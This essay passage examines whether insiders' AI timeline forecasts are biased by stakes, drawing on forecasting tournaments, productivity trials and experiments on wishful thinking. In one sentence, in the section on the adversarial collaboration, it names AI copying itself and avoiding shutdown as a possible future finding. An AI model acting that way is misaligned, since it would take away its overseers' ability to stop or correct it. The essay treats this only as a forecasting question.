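Everyone expected AI to save time, but it slowed the work down. The developers' forecasts came closest, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but even afterwards they believed AI had made them faster. This casts doubt on the idea that insiders are right because they see AI at work every day. Lab employees' sense that AI is speeding up their research may be just as unreliable, so measurements such as OpenAI's success rates deserve more weight than impressions.

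The errors don't match people's interests well, either. Economists were as far off as the machine-learning experts, although they are supposed to be the sceptics and few of them earn more if AI helps programmers. Both groups probably relied on the same impressive benchmark results.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. The ten who had returned from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. The returning developers' original forecast of 24% was therefore less foolish than it looked in 2025, since it roughly described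 how much AI would help them a year later.

### When nearly everyone predicts too little

Two people in 2022 could have given AI the same even chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 for different reasons. One might have worked out how fast companies were increasing the computing power they used for training, while the other might just have wanted AI to arrive. Both would have beaten almost everyone in XPT by the same margin, and their scores wouldn't show which of them had evidence for the forecast.

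Since 2022, most surprises in AI benchmarks have come from progress that was faster than expected, even by specialists. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers measured how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same year, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes already. These researchers knew the subject as well as anyone, but an enthusiast who had doubled all their numbers would have looked more accurate.

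Questions where progress fell short of expectations give a fairer test, and XPT included two about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic on both questions, and the experts were more so.

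Better knowledge would explain why experts did better on AI, but not why they did worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. Both results would make sense if experts generally expect technology to advance quickly, as Tichy found in the German and Austrian surveys two decades earlier. Two questions are little evidence for this, though, and the experts may have been misled by optimistic government targets rather than by their own hopes.

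Asking forecasters for ranges can also help to distinguish knowledge from luck, because an informed person should be able to give a narrow range that contains the answer. Some of the AI Digest's respondents gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to be right. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained the result, so these respondents were slightly too cautious. Only 58% of the ranges for the companies' revenue did. People who follow AI closely seem to know a good deal about benchmarks and less about how fast revenue will grow.

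### Whether discussion brings views together

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strict version of the idea that sharing information should end disagreement. Two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If they still disagree at that point, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them is reasoning incorrectly, and wishful thinking is only one of many possible errors.

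XPT was partly a test of whether real people's forecasts converge. Its organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts, and participants debated in teams for months. At the end, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to the tournament's 2023 report, the two groups had hardly converged.

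A smaller study followed in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

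| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group revised its estimates. Many participants said something other than the discussion had changed theirs.

The organisers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. However, one reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The groups also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

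The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

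The organisers also looked for questions whose answers would settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. So most of the disagreement did not come from facts that only one side had, or that both would soon learn.

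One reader suggested that vanity may have kept the worried participants from changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. That is a fair point, but superforecasters owe their reputation to sober predictions, and suddenly predicting doom might damage it. The study doesn't show that either motive had any effect. People with different assumptions about how the world changes would have failed to agree in the same way even if none of them cared about the outcome. The organisers found that both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers changed their minds, so some participants may have been influenced by their peers as much as by the arguments.

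Participants in both studies exchanged arguments and published evidence, but nobody could share an AI company's internal results, the kind of information that matters most for timelines. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so a researcher who had watched an unreleased model work might have changed their views more than another essay did.

Events seem to narrow disagreements more than debate does. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, although nobody had organised a discussion.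 The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts widened.

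## How to separate desire from job choice and knowledge

An engineer may expect AGI in three years and a professor in thirty because they held different beliefs before they chose their jobs, because the engineer has inside knowledge, or because the engineer owns shares in an AI company. Even if both answer honestly and mean the same thing by AGI, a single survey can't show that the shares caused the difference, however many people answer it, because it can't rule out the other two explanations.

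### A forecast as a sum

Write a person's forecast, in years until AGI, as

F = B + K + dS + e

B is prior belief, the number of years the person would expect to wait without the stake or any inside knowledge. K is the number of years that private information adds to or subtracts from that wait. S is 1 for someone with a stake and 0 for someone without, and d is the desire effect, or how many years the stake moves the forecast. The last term, e, is noise, such as rounding to the nearest decade. A public forecast would need another term for any exaggeration meant to impress the audience.

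Suppose the engineer originally expected 12 years, but seeing unreleased models shortened that by five years and owning shares shortened it by four, giving a forecast of three years. The professor, who has no shares or inside knowledge, forecasts 30. The shares account for four of the 27 years between the two forecasts. A researcher who knows only the forecasts and which of the two people owns shares might attribute all 27 years to the shares.

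The same mistake is possible with thousands of people. Regressing forecasts on stakes means fitting the straight line that best predicts F from S. If the researcher leaves out B and K, the slope of that line will on average be

b = d + Cov(B, S)/Var(S) + Cov(K, S)/Var(S)

Cov is covariance, which measures how far two things rise and fall together, and Var is variance, which measures how much one thing varies. Each fraction is the slope from regressing the left-out variable on the stake. Since S is either 0 or 1, each fraction is a difference between two averages. One is how much shorter a wait stakeholders expected to begin with, and the other is how much further their private information moved their forecasts. For the engineer and the professor, the equation is −27 = −4 − 18 − 5. Statisticians call the terms other than d omitted-variable bias.

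B includes any desire a person had before taking the job or acquiring the shares, so d measures only how the job or shares affect the forecast, not the full effect of desire.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a regression of this kind on 289 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences in 2018. They asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Academics expected to wait about 9% longer than people in industry when the regression controlled only for professional background, such as citations, and 19% longer when it also controlled for other factors, such as region of education and the version of the question. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second is compatible with anything from a 16% shorter wait to a 69% longer one. Even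 a precise result wouldn't have been an estimate of d, because the regression didn't control for what people believed before they chose an employer.

The regression also included how good or bad respondents expected such machines to be for humanity, on a scale from −2 to 2. This is close to AI Impacts' suggestion to check whether people who expect good results from AI also expect it sooner. Each additional point of optimism was associated with an expected wait only about 3% shorter, with a margin of error from 24% shorter to 24% longer. That is some evidence against optimism strongly affecting forecast dates, although expecting a good outcome isn't quite the same as wanting it soon.

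### A gap without any desire

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers, half think AGI will probably arrive by 2035 (believers) and half don't (doubters). If 20% of the believers but only 5% of the doubters join an AI lab, the labs employ 100 believers and 25 doubters, so 80% of their staff are believers. Of the 875 engineers who work elsewhere, 400 are believers, or about 46%. This leaves a gap of 34 percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind.

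Desire could also have a small effect. If five of the 25 doubters at the labs receive shares, begin to hope for the outcome, and become believers, the proportion of believers among lab staff rises to 84%. But slightly stronger selection would produce the same survey results, as the last column of the table shows.

| | Selection only | Selection and desire | Stronger selection, no desire |
|---|---|---|---|
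| Believers at the start | 500 | 500 | 505 |
| Believers who join a lab | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 105 (20.8%) |
| Doubters who join a lab | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) | 20 (4.0%) |
| Doubters converted at a lab | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Believers among lab staff | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Believers elsewhere | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

A researcher who surveys all 1,000 engineers once can't distinguish the last two columns, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The columns differ in what five people believed before they were hired, which the researcher didn't ask about.

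Differences in who answers a survey can also hide a gap between lab staff and outsiders. If half of the believers outside the labs answer a survey about AGI but only a quarter of the doubters do, believers will make up 63% of the outsiders' answers instead of 46%. If all the lab staff answer, the gap shrinks from 34 points to 17. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on computers with subjective experience, only two of whom worked in industry. They recruited partly through research groups on the subject, and they similarly warn that people who find such minds likely or important are probably overrepresented.

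### The same people before and after

Researchers can ask the same person for a forecast before and after they take a job at a lab. Subtracting the first forecast from the second removes the effect of prior belief, as long as that belief stayed the same. Subtracting the change among people who stayed in their old jobs then removes the effect of public news, if both groups react to it alike. The remaining difference combines the effect of desire with the effect of whatever the person learned at the lab.

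A new job at an AI company usually brings both shares and inside knowledge, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. To separate their effects, researchers could study people for whom only one changes. An employee who receives a new share grant already had access to the models, while someone who leaves but keeps their shares loses only that access. Two engineers who join the same team six months apart may hold shares of very different value because the share price jumped in between. All of these comparisons are imperfect. For example, companies may give the largest grants to their most committed staff, and people who joined before the price rose may have been more convinced than those who came later.

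People also change jobs because their beliefs are already changing. Someone who becomes more convinced every year may join a lab in the third year and be still more convinced in the fourth, even if the shares have no effect on their beliefs. To detect this trend, a researcher needs several forecasts from before the move.

Forecasts recorded before hiring would show what people believed before they had a stake. An outside group could ask doctoral students in machine learning for their AGI dates every year, wait to see who joins a lab, and compare the recruits' later forecasts with those of students who had given the same dates but went elsewhere. An even better comparison would be between people who narrowly got a job at a lab and people who narrowly missed one, since both groups wanted to work there. The labs shouldn't collect the forecasts themselves, because applicants might give the dates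 they thought an employer wanted to hear. These designs rule out the stake as the cause of the original belief, but recruits still learn things that the others don't, which could also change their forecasts. Shane Legg's forecast from before DeepMind covers only one person, and nobody appears to have published such a study of a group.

The closest attempt came from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. Nearly all the evidence of a delay came from the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years. For example, their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who gave years for fixed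 probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40.

Zhang and colleagues studied how forecasts change over time, not why. Their published background data on the people they contacted covers gender, citations and education, but not employer. Someone could look up where the 49 people who answered twice worked in each year, but few are likely to have moved from a university to a company in three years. They were also an unusual group. Only 14% of the people who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates.

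According to Murphy and colleagues, only one survey before their own panel, LEAP, had compared the same AI experts' answers over time, and it recontacted people from the same 2016 group. LEAP is more promising because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. It records each person's main employer when they enrol. To separate desire from job choice and knowledge, the institute would need to repeat the question about AGI regularly, update members' employers, and ask whether they own shares in AI companies.

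### When a secret becomes public

Private information becomes public when a company releases a model or publishes its internal figures. If lab staff forecast early dates because they know about an unpublished result, outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs once the result is out. In the example, the professor's forecast would fall from 30 years to about 25. Any remaining gap comes from prior belief, desire or other private information.

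The lab staff's reaction would be just as useful. They have already known the news for months, so their forecasts should barely change on the day it is announced. If their forecasts do change, the cause must be something other than new information, perhaps the public's excitement or a jump in the value of their shares.

The method has weaknesses. By the time a result is public, staff may already be looking at the next one, so the gap could persist even if it came entirely from knowledge. People with different prior beliefs can also react differently to the same news. A professor who thinks benchmarks have little to do with intelligence won't change a forecast by five years because a model scores well on one. The AI Digest's survey was running when OpenAI announced o3 and found that benchmark forecasts rose afterwards, but it didn't compare insiders with outsiders, and apparently no one else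 has. LEAP's monthly surveys would make the comparison possible, although few of its members work at the leading companies.

### Stakes assigned at random

If a researcher assigns stakes by lottery, people with and without a stake will have the same prior beliefs and private information on average. Both fractions in the formula are then zero, and the slope b measures d.

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) separated desire from job choice and knowledge in an experiment with 145 Oxford students. Each student looked at 12 wheat price charts, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price on day 100. In half the sessions the students were "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they were "Bakers", who had to buy wheat and earned more if it was low. In most sessions the price could change a student's pay by up to £12. Every student could also earn a bonus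 for an accurate prediction, so both groups had the same reason to be right.

On average, the Farmers predicted a price £452 higher than the Bakers did (standard error £123), a modest difference given that possible prices ran from £4,000 to £16,000. The £452 figure excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes reported a higher or lower number than their best guess. Including them reduces the difference to £390. That fits a motive Mayraz had expected. A cautious Farmer might predict a low price as insurance, to earn the bonus if wheat did sell for little.

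The students who were more confident in their predictions showed the larger bias (£628 against £276). If students had thought the price was unpredictable and just entered the number they liked, the less confident ones should have shown the larger bias. However, everyone in a session had the same role and there were only 12 sessions, so if something about a session affected everybody in the room, the result is less certain than the standard error suggests.

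In *Wishful betting*, Lahav and Santo (2022) also gave people a profit from either buying or selling wheat. Their subjects bet more on the prices they wanted, but unlike in the earlier study, their stated beliefs were not biased. So even for wheat, it is unsettled whether a stake changes beliefs.

No one seems to have assigned stakes at random to people who forecast AI, though a small experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A researcher could give half of a group of AI experts a contract that pays $500 if a benchmark score passes a certain level by the end of the year, give the other half a contract that pays if it doesn't, and ask everyone for a forecast. This is better than comparing owners with non-owners, because people who own something tend to learn more about it, as Hanlon and colleagues found with energy shares. With opposite contracts, both groups have the same reason to read up on the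 benchmark.

$500 means little to someone whose shares are worth millions. An AI company could test a more realistic incentive by paying a randomly chosen half of its staff their yearly bonus in shares and the other half in cash. Both halves would see the same models. But most of the staff would already own shares, so the study would measure only the effect of owning more. Researchers also can't randomly assign someone a life's work or a fear of extinction.

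### Prizes, bets and anonymity

People who are paid for accuracy can expect to earn less if they say something they don't believe. Payment should therefore reduce strategic statements and careless answers, but it may not reduce sincere wishful thinking, because wishful thinkers already believe their forecasts are accurate.

Mayraz tested this by raising the maximum bonus for accuracy. In one well-known economic theory, people partly choose their beliefs. They enjoy looking forward to a good outcome, but restrain themselves when mistakes cost money. In Mayraz's own theory, they don't restrain themselves. For the wheat experiment, the two theories predict

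bias ∝ stake × uncertainty / accuracy bonus

bias ∝ stake × uncertainty

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and uncertainty is the variance of a person's beliefs about the price. Under the first theory, raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the bias to a fifth. Instead the difference between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with a £1 bonus, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could easily be chance, but the predicted fall clearly didn't happen. Five pounds is still too little to show how people behave when a mistake could ruin them.

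Both theories also predict more bias where people are less certain, and Mayraz found this pattern. The difference was £635 on the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the others. People are far less certain about when AGI will arrive than about next year's benchmark scores. If the pattern holds for AI, a study that uses short-term questions because they resolve quickly will underestimate how much desire affects AGI timelines.

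LEAP pays its members for accuracy, while Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour in their 2026 survey of economic forecasts and offered prizes for the best explanations. The two surveys had different participants and questions, so comparing them won't show how payment affected the forecasts. To find out, a researcher would have to offer accuracy prizes to a random half of a panel and see whether the gap between industry staff and academics was smaller in that half. Nobody appears to have tried this. Prizes may not make much difference. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which prizes improved forecasts, but Schaak found no significant improvement when people predicted farmers' attitudes to risk. Prizes also can't reward correct forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect them.

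Desire can bias people's bets even when it doesn't bias their stated beliefs. Lahav and Santo's subjects bet on what they wanted, although the beliefs they stated were unbiased. Forsythe (1999) also reported that traders in election markets were biased towards the outcomes they preferred, even with their own money at risk. An AI employee's bet would be especially hard to interpret, because someone with most of their wealth in AI shares has a good reason to bet against AGI as insurance, and someone who expects AGI to make money useless has no reason to bet on it.

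Comparing anonymous with public forecasts would measure strategic speech directly, but not wishful thinking. If a researcher randomly tells half of a group that their names will appear beside their forecasts, any difference between the halves comes from answering publicly. However, staff of a small lab may doubt that an answer labelled with their employer and job is anonymous, in which case the two halves would look alike even if everyone was exaggerating. Existing anonymous surveys of AI researchers and public forecasts by executives come from different people, and no one seems to have randomly assigned anonymous and public answers within one group.

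### How many people a study needs

Karger and colleagues had 27 employees of AI companies and 69 economists, and the two groups gave the same median growth forecast. How large a difference could such a survey have missed? Researchers usually want 80% power, which means four chances in five of detecting a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest difference that meets this standard is about

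2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers are spread. For 27 and 69 people, the result is 0.64.

That is a large difference. Respondents also gave the probability that AI progress would be slow until 2030. The middle half of the answers from AI experts (company employees and policy researchers together) ran from 16.5% to 60%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 32 percentage points. If the economists' answers were equally spread out, the survey would have had a one-in-five chance of missing a true gap in which company employees put the chance of slow progress 20 points lower than economists did. A null result from groups this small therefore rules out a huge bias but not a moderate one.

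Experiments have found smaller effects. Mayraz's £452 effect was about 0.27 standard deviations of the students' predictions, by a rough calculation from the published regression. Krizan and Windschitl's average effect for realistic events was 0.20. The table shows how many people each group would need for 80% power. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two forecasts, and a lower correlation would require more people.

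| True difference (standard deviations) | Per group, one survey | Per group, same people asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 26 |
| 0.27 | 216 | 87 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 157 |

Zhang and colleagues' 49 people are far too few. Even if ten had moved into industry between the surveys, comparing them with the other 39 would have reliably detected only effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or more.

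LEAP is larger, but measuring the effect of a job change with it would still be difficult. In its first three waves, 263 of its experts worked outside industry. To detect an effect the size of Mayraz's, about 55 of them, or roughly one in five, would have to take jobs at AI companies while the panel is running. A lottery would make much better use of the panel because all 339 experts could take part. If half of them held each kind of contract, a single question could detect a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations. Asking several questions, as Mayraz did with the charts, could make it possible to detect smaller effects.
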